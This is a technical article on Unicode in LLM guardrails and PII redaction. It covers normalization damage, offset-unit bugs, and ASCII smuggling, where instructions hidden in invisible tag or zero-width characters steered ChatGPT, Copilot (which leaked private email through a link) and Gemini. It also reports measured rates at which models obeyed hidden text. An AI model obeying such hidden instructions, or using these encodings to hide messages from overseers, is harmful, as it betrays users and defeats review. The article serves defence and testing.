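Developers also have to decide whether to normalize a classifier's training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing it removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from. Its final version trains on raw text and normalizes only the text it classifies.

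### Normalization in a personal-data check

Checks for private data often use patterns, which match text as literally as a word list does. *Contains PII* documents such a check in the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Guardrails library. The check looks for items such as card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, and can mask them or block the request. A pattern for an email address needs @ (U+0040), so an address with the full-width version (U+FF20) would not match. A zero-width space inside a card number would also prevent a match, because it breaks up the digits.

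The check now normalizes the text to close both gaps. NFKC alone would fix only the at sign because it leaves a zero-width space in place. A check like this must also delete such characters. An optional setting looks for personal data in base64, percent codes and hexadecimal. If the check masks what it finds, the positions refer to the normalized text and may not match the original.

NFKC does not convert the digits used in Arabic or Hindi into 0–9. JavaScript's `\d` matches only 0–9, so a filter needs a separate pattern to catch phone numbers written in those digits. Someone who types a phone number this way is probably not trying to evade the filter.

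### What the treatments damage

NFKC turns x² into x2, which most readers can still interpret. It also turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and 5¼ into 51⁄4. A main model that receives a recipe or mathematics question after this normalization may give a wrong answer, and nothing in the text shows that normalization changed it.

Even NFC can alter a name. Unicode has duplicate code points for some Chinese characters, originally encoded because of small differences in shape, and every normalization form replaces them with the standard character. For example, the older form of the character for "god" (U+FA19), which can occur in Japanese surnames, becomes U+795E. Someone who writes their surname with the older form may see it written with the standard character in the reply or the log.

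Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters does much more damage to text actually written in another script. The Russian form of Sarah, Сара, becomes "Capa". The Russian word сор, "litter", becomes "cop", so a filter that lists the English word would block an ordinary Russian sentence that contains it.

Deleting combining marks damages text in other languages. In Polish and French, it removes accents that distinguish words. In Hindi, several vowel signs are combining marks, so कुल ("total") loses its vowel sign and becomes कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow").

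Removing invisible characters is no safer, because it can change a text's meaning, spelling or appearance. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to stop two letters from joining. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the same character. In Sinhala, removing the zero-width joiner from "Sri Lanka" spoils the appearance of "Sri". Emoji also use the joiner, and without it the woman technologist appears as a woman and a laptop. NFKC_Casefold deletes both the joiner and the non-joiner everywhere.

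The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing joiners in usernames and other identifiers only where they affect the appearance of the text, for example between two letters that would otherwise connect. A similar rule could protect ordinary messages, but it would have to exempt emoji and follow the conventions of each script. The consortium notes that the general rule still permits many sequences in Tamil that look identical.

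### Rewriting, rejecting or flagging

A developer who finds an unusual spelling can rewrite the text, refuse it or pass it on with a warning. Rewriting gives every component the same string, which prevents the ordering error. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, so NFC is a reasonable rewrite for whole messages, apart from the rare names it changes. The stronger treatments are too destructive for a multilingual service, and the 2% evasion rate that Creanga and Dinu achieved with their mapping applies only to English text.

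The damage matters less if only the filter receives the rewritten version. The filter can make several temporary copies of the message, for example one converted with NFKC_Casefold and one with the skeleton, and compare each with listed words converted the same way. The main model still receives "2⁵" and "Сара". The filter should also search the original, since each conversion discards information. This requires a few extra searches, and Russian words that resemble English ones can still trigger false alarms.

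*Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for linguistic research, reaches a similar compromise. It adopts NFKC, which other specialists call "destructive", but stores the original spelling beside the normalized one. A log could also store both, so reviewers could search for ordinary words and still see exactly what the user typed.

A service can reject a new username if NFKC would change it, because the user can choose another. For email addresses, the Unicode Consortium suggests either forbidding a registration that breaks its rules or allowing an appeal. Rejection is less suitable for whole messages, since the NFKC test would block any message containing x² or ½, and a blanket ban on joiners would block ordinary Persian text.

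Flagging leaves the text unchanged and treats the odd spelling as evidence. Few ordinary words mix scripts, so a word that does, such as "pаypal", is a useful signal. The Unicode Consortium's test lists the scripts in which each character is used and checks whether all the characters share one. Its rules count Japanese, which normally combines several scripts, as a single writing system. The Consortium also limits display names in email to four combining marks in a row, which would catch heavy stacks of marks but not one accent on each letter.

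Tests for mixed scripts can flag harmless text and miss imitations. They flag "Δt" in a physics question because it combines Greek and Latin letters, but miss "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. For imitations in a single script, the Unicode Consortium recommends considering the context. A Cyrillic imitation of "circle" is reasonable in a Russian domain name but suspicious before ".com". Similarly, a filter could ignore Cyrillic words in a Russian message, but send an English message with a single Cyrillic word to a slower guard instead of blocking it.

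## Invisible characters that models can read

Unicode contains characters that most software does not display, but a tokenizer still turns them into tokens. A person may therefore approve an email that appears to contain one sentence when the model receives two.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* includes a harmless demonstration, a text file that some browsers display as empty square brackets. A script that lists the file's code points finds 12 more characters between the brackets, which spell the blog's name. The line takes 50 bytes, while empty brackets would take two. A program that counts grapheme clusters gets two in both cases, because Unicode's default rules attach each hidden character to the cluster before it. A length limit measured in grapheme clusters therefore doesn't limit hidden text.

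### An alphabet for labels

The characters between the brackets come from the Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, which Whistler and Adams (1999) proposed in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* for marking the language of a passage. A multilingual spelling checker, for example, needs labels showing where the French ends and the Spanish begins. Web pages can provide these in markup, but markup uses the same characters as the text, so a program must parse the page to separate them. Whistler and Adams wanted labels that a program could recognise or skip by checking whether a character's code point falls within a set range. Language codes such as "ja" for Japanese consist of ASCII characters, so the block contains copies of the space and all 94 printable ASCII characters, plus one character to open a language label and one to cancel it.

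The copies were invisible. A program could strip them, but one that did not interpret them was supposed to leave them unchanged, which may be why so much software preserves them. The proposal listed no known security issues.

The labels never caught on. Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010), in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, called them "an idea whose time never quite came" and retired them, since document headers and markup already served the same purpose. Unicode does not delete characters, however, and emoji later began using the block. The flag of England is a black flag followed by five tag characters that spell a region code and a sixth that ends the sequence. It is one grapheme cluster, seven code points, 14 UTF-16 code units and 28 bytes. In a proposal for such sequences, the Unicode Consortium wanted users to see some indication when their software did not support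 one, but software with no support for tags at all gives no indication.

Variation selectors are another invisible group. They choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a plain check mark and a coloured one, and Unicode has 256 of them (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*). After an ordinary letter they change nothing on screen, but they survive copying and pasting. Zero-width characters, such as the zero width space and the joiners, take up no room but affect line breaks or the shapes of neighbouring letters.

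Any of these can carry hidden data. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that two different invisible characters are enough to encode any text, so a scan for the Tags block alone can miss hidden text. Which characters are invisible depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that left no visible trace in any of them. It cautions that some of these may be visible in other programs. Variation selectors belong to a different Unicode category, so a filter that deletes only control and format characters misses all 256 of them.

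### What the tokenizer does with them

A byte-level tokenizer starts from a tag character's four UTF-8 bytes. The first two are always the same, and the last changes with the ASCII character that the tag character mirrors. These bytes are rare in training text, so each tag character usually takes several tokens. Gao and colleagues counted the tokens for variation selectors, which take three or four bytes each. More than 90% of the selectors took four tokens with the GPT-4 and Llama 2 tokenizers, and three with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Llama 2's tokenizer, which falls back to bytes for characters outside its vocabulary, therefore also passes the selectors to the model.

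Each byte sequence the model receives always corresponds to the same letter. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* infers that several models could have learned this correspondence from tag characters in their training data. Invisible characters can also affect a model without spelling anything. Gao and colleagues used automated search to find sequences of variation selectors that weakened the refusals of four older open models.

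A filter that searches only a copy of the message converted with NFKC_Casefold misses hidden text, because the conversion deletes invisible characters from that copy while the main model still receives the original. Converting only the filter's copy makes sense for look-alike letters, but invisible characters also have to be removed from the model's copy, unless the filter decodes them and checks what they spell.

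### Checking the screen or the code points

Many systems ask a person to confirm an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Embrace The Red points out that hidden text can turn this safeguard into a route for attacks, because the person forwards, pastes or approves text without knowing what else it contains. Reading the visible text more carefully does not reveal the hidden text.

Software that checks a picture of the message also cannot detect invisible characters, but it works well against phishing that uses them to break up words. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign that put an invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that email filters would not match them. Microsoft's scan for tag characters flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million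 the next day. Heavy use lasted about three months. The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI assistants.

Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, which turns the split word back into "funding". This works because a human has to be able to read the phishing message on screen. An instruction written in invisible characters and meant only for a model would not appear in the picture, so the filter would extract only the innocent text around it.

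Scanning the raw text works in both cases because every invisible character still has a code point. Microsoft's first version flagged anything in the Tags block and repeatedly raised false alarms on the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Once the team excluded those three, nearly all the remaining matches came from email-security software and from researchers testing the technique. The characters are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is strong evidence of an attempt to avoid detection. Microsoft did not depend on that evidence, because other layers, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

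### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

According to Cisco, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed on 11 January 2024 that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. Someone soon found that Grok, Twitter's assistant, did too.

Within a week Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported a related weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the weakness would be more serious as part of a longer attack, and demonstrated one in February. Following instructions in an email, Copilot found other private messages and wrote their contents as invisible characters in an ordinary-looking link, which would send them to a stranger if the user clicked it. Microsoft then opened a case. By July the demonstrations had stopped working and Copilot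 no longer seemed to display such links, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) reports that Microsoft had dealt with the problem.

Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's request for details of the fix, so other developers could not copy it. Microsoft (2025) later described its defences, which include fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. These rules can still protect the user after a hidden instruction has taken effect.

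Google reached the opposite conclusion about its assistant, Gemini. The security company FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a test in which a calendar showed an event called "Meeting." and Gemini read out the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name, and the recipient did not have to accept the invitation first.

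Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a change would not make users less prone to it. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes this reply, and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interprets it as leaving responsibility with the user. Google has a point, since anyone can also send a false invitation in plain text. But a user who suspects a false invitation can normally check the calendar, and here the calendar shows nothing wrong.

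DeepSeek and Grok also failed FireTail's test, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude passed. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* says these three passed because their input was cleaned. FireTail then hid text in an emoji. In its *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), Gemini and Grok followed the hidden text and four other assistants did not.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, expects its customers to filter out invisible characters in their own applications. In its guidance, it explains that models and programming languages interpret these characters in very different ways, and gives developers code to remove them before the text reaches a model. Rehberger had also said that applications should do the filtering, for replies as well as prompts. Leaving this to customers is reasonable for a company that sells access to a model, since some customers may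 need the raw text. It works less well for a finished assistant like Gemini, whose users cannot add their own filter.

### Instruction files for agents

Coding agents read instructions from files included in a project. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) collected 480 such files, including 234 named AGENTS.md and 110 named CLAUDE.md, from 85 code repositories. Agents also use skill files, a related kind that each describe a procedure and are loaded when they seem relevant. *SkillGate* (2026) explains that agents treat the contents of skill files as authoritative guidance, and that security scanners built to analyse code overlook instructions in prose.

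Many developers read instruction files as formatted pages, while the agent reads the raw text. *When Skills Lie* (2026) studied instructions in HTML comments, which disappear from the formatted page. A reviewer can see these comments by opening the raw file, but a tag character would remain invisible in any editor that does not draw it. A team that reviews instruction files by eye therefore also needs to scan their code points.

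### How often models follow hidden text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) reports the most systematic measurement so far. The test used 30 trivia questions, each with hidden text that asked for a wrong answer. The hidden text used either tag characters or zero-width characters. Graves ran five models with and without a tool for running Python code, collected 8,308 replies, and counted a model as compliant if it gave only the hidden answer.

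| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |

The last two columns combine the runs with and without tools. Access to Python raised every model's rate, because a model that could not read the characters directly could write a program to decode them. GPT-5.2 followed only zero-width text, while Opus followed tag characters more than twice as often as zero-width ones. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data but did not test this.

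These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or email. In three-quarters of the test conditions, the model was told in the system prompt that hidden text was present, and often how to decode it. An attacker who controls only a document cannot edit the system prompt. When the model was given no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without tools and 0–11% with them. With tools and full instructions, it reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

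A model with a low rate may still have read the hidden text, because a reply counted only if it answered the hidden request and not the visible question. In FireTail's calendar test, the model only had to treat the hidden words as part of the title.

Wording the hidden text as an order to ignore previous instructions lowered the average for Opus from 32.0% to 23.9% and raised it for Sonnet from 43.7% to 59.6%. Sonnet's rise may not come from the wording, because Graves used the aggressive wording only with full decoding instructions, while the average for the polite wording seems to include the runs with no hint.

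All five models are now at least a generation old, and Graves tested them through APIs, without whatever text cleaning a finished assistant may apply. The closest evidence for current assistants comes from Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026). Howard gave Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five visible problems, an optional challenge, and another problem that did not appear on the page but was in the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. The problem was hidden using the PDF format, so a scan for invisible Unicode characters would not have found it, but comparing the extracted text with an image of the page might have.

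### Removing the characters

The simplest defence is to delete every code point in the Tags block before the text reaches a filter or a model, but the range check that identifies them is easy to get wrong. In 1999, Whistler and Adams published a sample check for whole code points that joined its two comparisons with "or" instead of "and", so it classified every character as a tag.

UTF-16 writes a tag character as a surrogate pair, which is two code units from ranges that Unicode reserves for this purpose. A Java or JavaScript program that checks whether a single code unit falls between U+E0000 and U+E007F never finds a match, because no code unit is higher than U+FFFF. To detect tag characters this way, the program has to read whole code points.

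A program that reads code points correctly can still fail if it deletes them in a single pass. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* examines a Java function that developers commonly suggest online. Suppose a complete tag character sits between the two halves of another. The function deletes the complete character but keeps the two outer halves, because neither is a tag character on its own. The halves are then adjacent and form a new tag character, much as deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

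AWS's corrected function deletes unpaired surrogates as well as tag characters, and repeats the process until the string stops changing. The repetition is necessary only if the unpaired surrogates are left in, because nothing else can combine into a new tag character. Python needs only one pass either way, because adjacent surrogates do not merge in a Python string. AWS's Python version still removes unpaired surrogates because many models can recombine them.

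The corrected Java function also has a text unit mismatch. To check for a stray half of a surrogate pair, it cuts each code point down to 16 bits, which makes some legitimate characters above U+FFFF look like surrogates. It therefore deletes certain rare Chinese characters and all of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages. Testing the full code point would avoid this.

Customers can instead block such messages with AWS's guardrail service by describing tag characters as a forbidden topic. The five sample phrases AWS supplies for surrogate pairs actually encode variation selectors, so a team that copies them should check that the rule catches tag characters.

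AWS's functions also turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS considers a minor loss. A filter can preserve these flags by keeping their three exact sequences and deleting every other tag character. Checking only that a sequence is well formed could let a whole hidden message through, because the grammar in a draft of the emoji standard, *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2026), accepts an emoji followed by any number of tag characters and a terminator. An exact list does lose a few rare emoji, such as a flag of Texas that, according to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, only WhatsApp supports.

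A minimum count is a poor substitute for an exact list. Cisco's sample rule for scanning raw bytes fires on more than ten matches. One flag contains six tag characters, so two flags in a message trigger it, but a phishing email with a few split words passes.

Variation selectors need a different rule, because ordinary emoji and some Japanese names use them. A legitimate selector follows a character it can modify and never another selector, so a filter can delete any run of two or more selectors. For zero-width characters, Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encodings produce, because deleting every zero-width character would damage emoji and several written languages.

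The same cleaning should cover the model's replies, because the hidden text in the Copilot attack was in the model's output. Teams can check both inputs and replies with a scanner such as garak, whose *Ascii Smuggling* tests include tag characters.

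## Redaction positions counted in different units

Deleting invisible characters shifts the text after them, which matters because redactors mask by position. As in the José example, the program that finds private data and the program that masks it may count positions in different units. Even if the units agree, the mask can be wrong if the two programs hold different versions of the text.

### One phone number, four positions

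In the example message "👍🏽 Call Ana at 555-0134", 13 ASCII characters, including spaces, separate the emoji from the phone number, which is eight ASCII characters long. Only the emoji's length depends on the unit used. Offsets start from zero, and the end offset is the position just after the last digit.

| Text unit | Length of the emoji | Start of the number | End of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
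| Grapheme cluster | 1 | 14 | 22 |
| Code point | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| UTF-16 code unit | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Byte | 8 | 21 | 29 |

The next table shows what happens when the masking code receives the detector's offsets and applies them in its own unit.

| Detector counts | Masking code counts | Text masked | Part of the number left visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapheme clusters | Code points | " 555-013" | 4 |
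| Code points | UTF-16 code units | "t 555-01" | 34 |
| Grapheme clusters | UTF-16 code units | "at 555-0" | 134 |
| UTF-16 code units | Code points | "5-0134" | 55 |
| Bytes | Code points | "34" | 555-01 |

In the second case, a Python detector with JavaScript masking code, the log reads "👍🏽 Call Ana a********34". It contains eight asterisks for an eight-character number, and a dashboard that counts redactions would show the correct count of one. The last case is easier to catch in some languages because the end offset, 29, is past the end of the text, which has 23 code points. Python ignores the excess when it slices a string, while .NET's Substring method raises an error.

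The size of the leak depends on the text before the private data. If that text has length a in the detector's unit and b in the masking code's unit, the mask is misplaced by d = b − a. For an ASCII entity of length L, min(|d|, L) characters stay visible. The mask starts too early and exposes the end of the entity when d is positive, and starts too late and exposes the beginning when d is negative.

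With n skin-toned thumbs-ups before the number, the shift grows in proportion to n.

| Detector's unit, then masking code's unit | Shift d | Emoji needed to expose the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Grapheme clusters, code points | n | 8 |
| Code points, UTF-16 code units | 2n | 4 |
| Grapheme clusters, UTF-16 code units | 3n | 3 |
| Bytes, code points | −6n | 2 |

After four emoji, the Python and JavaScript pair produces "👍🏽👍🏽👍🏽👍🏽 Call********555-0134", which hides Ana's name and shows the entire number. Every earlier emoji in a chat transcript adds to the shift, even if it is far from the number. In a long transcript, a redactor can therefore work well on the first few messages and miss everything by the end. A test on short messages would underestimate the problem.

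Code point and UTF-16 code unit counts differ only for text containing characters above U+FFFF, so a team could test a Python detector and JavaScript masking code on French, Hindi and ordinary Chinese and find nothing wrong. The same tests would quickly reveal a confusion between bytes and code points.

### What the products count

Microsoft's Azure language service counts offsets in grapheme clusters by default, but callers can choose code points or UTF-16 code units with the stringIndexType parameter. Microsoft warns that the default offsets can cause problems with methods such as .NET's Substring, which may stop in the middle of a visible character.

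Google Cloud's *Class SdpFindingLocation (0.7.2)*, part of the interface to its prompt-screening service Model Armor, gives each finding in a text both a `byte_range` and a `codepoint_range`. Because the field names include the unit, a developer is unlikely to mistake one range for the other, but may still have to convert them. For example, the .NET version of Google's data loss prevention service offers the same two ranges, but neither matches the UTF-16 positions that .NET strings use.

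Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, is harder to use safely. The current reference page, AWS's *PiiEntity*, describes the start and end as offsets to the "first character" and "last character" but does not define a character. Older wording, preserved in the documentation of Amazonka, a third-party Haskell library for AWS, specified code points. The description of the end offset is also misleading. In AWS's sample output, the name in "Hello Zhang Wei" runs from 6 to 15, and position 15 is the comma after the name. A developer who took the description literally would mask one character too many, which does little harm.

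The missing unit matters more because AWS's .NET example passes Comprehend's offsets directly to Substring. Its sample text is plain ASCII, so the example works. If Comprehend still counts code points, the same code would extract "t 555-01" from the thumbs-up message.

Presidio, a widely used open-source redactor that began at Microsoft, also doesn't state the unit. The examples in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* give only start and end numbers. Presidio is written in Python, so these are positions in code points, and a Python program can use them directly. But developers can also run Presidio as a web service, and a JavaScript program that calls it receives the same numbers with no indication that they need converting.

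| Service | Documented unit | Where the phone number should start |
|---|---|---|
| Azure language service | Grapheme clusters by default; code points or UTF-16 code units on request | 15 by default (under Unicode 8.0), 15 or 17 on request |
| Google Model Armor | Bytes and code points, in separate fields | 21 and 15 |
| Amazon Comprehend | "Character", undefined | 15, if the older wording still applies |
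| Presidio | None stated | 15, from Python's string positions |

### Grapheme clusters under Unicode 8.0

Azure's entry in the table is 15, whereas current Unicode rules give 14. Azure's default follows Unicode 8.0 (2015), which put skin-tone modifiers in the class "Other". Programs following those rules therefore split the hand from its skin tone and counted two clusters. Davis (2016), in *Fixing breaking properties for emoji*, listed the gaps in the rules and proposed rules to close them. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UAX #29, Unicode Text Segmentation* (2016), version 9.0 added classes and rules to prevent such splits.

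The two versions disagree about other text too, and not always in the same direction.

| Text | Clusters, Unicode 8.0 | Clusters, current rules | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up with skin tone | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman technologist | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flag of England | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Two national flags side by side | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| अनुच्छेद (Hindi, "article" or "paragraph") | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Each national flag consists of two special letters. The old rules never allowed a break between such letters, so any number of adjacent flags formed a single cluster. The Hindi word, an example from Microsoft's documentation, differs because Unicode later began to keep certain joined consonants together.

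For the thumbs-up message, the old cluster count happens to equal the code-point count, so a Python program that wrongly treated Azure's default offsets as code points would still mask the number correctly. A developer who tested it with this emoji might conclude that the units were the same. Testing with an é written as e plus an accent would reveal the error, because that é is one cluster in both versions but two code points.

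A developer who follows the documentation more carefully and looks for a library that splits text into graphemes, as Microsoft suggests, could do worse. A current library would place the number at 14–22, so applying Azure's 15–23 to its graphemes would leave the number's first digit, 5, visible. Microsoft's *KnownStringIndexType enum* recommends the default for .NET programs that use the StringInfo class, but even then, whether the counts match depends on the versions in use. An older page, Microsoft's *StringInfo Class*, defines a text element in a way that counts the hand and the skin tone separately, but a version of StringInfo that followed the current rules would count them as one.

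These results follow from the documented rules, but the live service might behave differently. A .NET developer can avoid the problem by requesting positions in UTF-16 code units and using ordinary string methods.

### The right unit in the wrong text

Two programs that count in the same unit can still mask the wrong words if they measure offsets in different versions of the text.

The FMS Guardrails Orchestrator is an open-source program from IBM that sends text to separate detectors and combines their results. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* now labels a guardrails service built on it as legacy. In June 2024, flaviabeo described a test of the orchestrator in *Detected PII word's "start" and "end" are returning the wrong positions*. The second sentence of the test message contained an email address at positions 41–54, but the orchestrator reported one at 12–25, where the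 message reads "they are stup".

The orchestrator had split the message into sentences before sending it to the detector. The second sentence begins at position 29, and the address begins 12 characters into that sentence, so the correct position is 29 + 12 = 41. The orchestrator never added the 29. It required one result per sentence, including an empty result for a sentence with no findings, but the detector did not return one for every sentence, so the orchestrator could not match findings to sentences. The message was plain ASCII, so choosing a different text unit would not have helped.

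The developers decided that the detectors had to be corrected and that, until then, the orchestrator would return a clear error instead of a wrong position. This is safer for a redactor, but a company whose detector keeps violating the agreed response format will have an outage. Alauda's *AI Guardrails for LLM safety*, the documentation for a similar deployment, specifies the response the orchestrator needed, with one entry for each piece of text submitted.

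Amazon's Bedrock guardrail checks avoid this ambiguity by identifying the text that each position refers to. According to AWS's *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResultEntry*, each finding includes the number of the message and of the content block within it, and the offsets are counted from the start of that block. The offsets are in characters, but the page does not define "character".

### Positions in masked text

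LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, had a different version of the problem. It can use Presidio to replace private data with placeholders before a request reaches the model, then restore the original values in the reply. In an example from LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, the model receives a placeholder instead of "Jane Doe" and uses it in a greeting, which the user sees as "Hey Jane Doe, nice to meet you!"

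To restore masked values, LiteLLM must record which original value each placeholder replaced. Presidio returns each placeholder's position in the masked text. In March 2026, firestaerter3's *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking* reported that LiteLLM was using those positions to extract the original values from the unmasked text.

In the message "hello world, my name is Ana. My number is: 034453334", the name is at positions 24–27 and the number at 43–52. Presidio replaces "Ana" with `<PERSON>`, which is five characters longer, so the phone placeholder starts at 48 in the masked text. If LiteLLM reads the original message from position 48, it stores only "3334" as the phone number. The name's placeholder occupies 24–32, where the original message has "Ana. My ", so a reply that should begin "Hello Ana!" would begin "Hello Ana. My !"

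The misread positions mostly damaged the restored reply. In an older version of the function, LiteLLM still sent the model Presidio's masked text, so the error did not reveal the number to the model's provider.

LiteLLM's tests could not have found this bug. They used the name "Jane Doe", which has eight characters, the same as its placeholder `<PERSON>`, so replacing it did not shift the text after it. The phone number came last in the message, so the extra length of its placeholder did not matter either. A name of any other length would have exposed the bug.

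The proposed repair reads each original value from the unmasked message, using the positions that Presidio's detector reported there. It must then match each placeholder to the right detection, which is difficult when a message contains two phone numbers. An automated reviewer of an earlier version, *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking for Anthropic native API*, warned that the two numbers could be swapped. The developer replied that the code sorted both the placeholders and the detections from right to left, which keeps the pairs in order.

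Sorting works as long as both lists contain the same items, but Presidio does not guarantee this. When one detection lies inside another, Presidio masks only the larger. In "Ana lives on Washington Street", a detector might label "Ana" and "Washington" as people and "Washington Street" as a place. The masked text would contain one `<PERSON>`, but the list of detections would have two. Code that matched them by type from the right would pair Ana's placeholder with "Washington". The program that creates a placeholder should record the original value at the same time, so that the pairs don't have to be reconstructed later.

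A separate fix, recorded in CodSpeed's *fix(presidio): use correct text positions in anonymize_text*, went into a LiteLLM staging branch in April 2026. Restoring values in a streamed reply is also difficult because a placeholder may arrive in two parts.

### Normalization between detection and masking

A detector that normalizes its input reports positions in the normalized text, which can differ from positions in the original. The most extreme case is ﷺ (U+FDFA), an Arabic phrase of blessing that NFKC expands from one code point to 18. According to the Unicode Consortium, it also grows the most in UTF-8, from three bytes to 33.

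If this character replaces the thumbs-up in the example, the phone number lies at 14–22 in the original text and 31–39 in the normalized text, counting code points in both. The original is only 22 code points long, so Python masking code that applied the normalized positions to it would put the mask after the number instead of over it, producing "ﷺ Call Ana at 555-0134********".

Smaller changes cause smaller leaks. If a message contains é as two code points and the detector converts the message to NFC, everything after that letter moves one place to the left. Masking the original text at the reported position then leaves the last digit visible, just as confusing clusters with code points would. NFC usually doesn't lengthen text, but it can, as with the Hebrew letter U+FB2C, which becomes three code points.

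### Naming the unit and the text

The easiest fix is to label each position with its unit and the text it refers to. A field called `start_utf16` is less likely to be misused than one called `start`, and an identifier for the exact text, such as a message number or a hash, would have exposed the confusion in both the FMS and LiteLLM bugs.

Grapheme clusters are less suitable for passing positions between programs than bytes, code points or UTF-16 code units, because a new version of Unicode can change how an existing string divides into clusters but not how it divides into the other units. The Unicode Consortium's *Setting expectations for grapheme clusters* also cautions that no single set of segmentation rules suits every purpose. Masking code can still use clusters after converting the positions it receives. If a mask ends between a letter and its accent, the code can extend the mask to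 the end of the cluster so that no stray accent remains.

Converting an offset requires the original text. To turn a code-point offset into a UTF-16 offset, a program adds one for every earlier code point above U+FFFF. The thumbs-up and its skin tone both qualify, so 15 becomes 17. For a byte offset, the program adds up the UTF-8 lengths of the earlier code points, which gives 4 + 4 + 13 = 21. When converting back to code points, the program may find an offset that falls inside a character, such as byte 2 of the emoji. It should treat that as an error, because a correct detector that counted in the stated unit would not have produced it.

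A customer can sometimes avoid using positions. Microsoft's *Text Analytics API (v3.1-preview.4)*, an old preview of Azure's interface, returned a masked copy of the text along with the list of findings. The customer can store that copy if the service's masking is good enough. Software that restores values later, or highlights them for a reviewer, still needs the positions.

### Keeping a position map

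A program that changes text before searching it can keep a position map, which links each piece of the new text to the piece of the original that produced it. For every code point j in the new text, the map stores a start s(j) and an end e(j) in the original. When a detector reports a span from p to q in the new text, the masking code computes

original start = min s(j), original end = max e(j), for p ≤ j < q.

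In the ﷺ example, the first 18 entries of the map all point to the original range 0–1. Position 31 maps to 14–15 and position 38 to 21–22, so the reported span 31–39 becomes 14–22 and the mask covers the whole number.

The same calculation handles shortened text. If the program combines e and an accent into é, the new letter's map entry covers both original code points. If it deletes a zero-width space from the middle of a card number, the span from the first digit to the last still includes the deleted character. When a detector marks only part of an expanded character, the map returns the whole original character, so any error hides slightly too much text.

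Normalization can also reorder accents, so it is simpler for a map to link each letter and its accents as a group than to track each accent individually.

When the text goes through several steps, each step needs its own map, and the program applies the maps in reverse order. If a step splits a message into pieces, every position in a piece differs from its position in the original by the same amount, so the map for each piece is a single number. In the FMS example, that number was 29 for the second sentence. LiteLLM now splits very large messages into overlapping pieces before calling Presidio and, according to its documentation, merges the detections back onto the original text. If the detector labels tokens instead of characters, the pipeline must also convert token positions to character positions.

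A full map between original and normalized positions takes two numbers for every code point. Most text does not change under normalization, so a program can store only the places where the difference between the two positions changes. Masking the normalized text would avoid the map, but the output would keep any damage from normalization, such as 2⁵ turned into 25.

### Replacing from right to left

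Masking one item can shift the positions of the items after it. In code points, "Ana" lies at 8–11 in the thumbs-up message and the number at 15–23. If a Python program first replaces the name with `<PERSON>`, which is five characters longer, the number moves to 20–28. If the program then replaces the detector's original range, 15–23, the result is `👍🏽 Call <PERSON<PHONE_NUMBER>-0134`.

The usual remedy is to make replacements from the end of the text backward. Replacing the number first changes only the text after position 15, so the name stays at 8–11. In the LiteLLM review, firestaerter3 gives this as the reason for sorting the detections by descending position. LiteLLM also needs this order because the fix adds a random suffix to each placeholder, for example to distinguish two phone numbers, and the suffix makes the text longer than the version Presidio measured.

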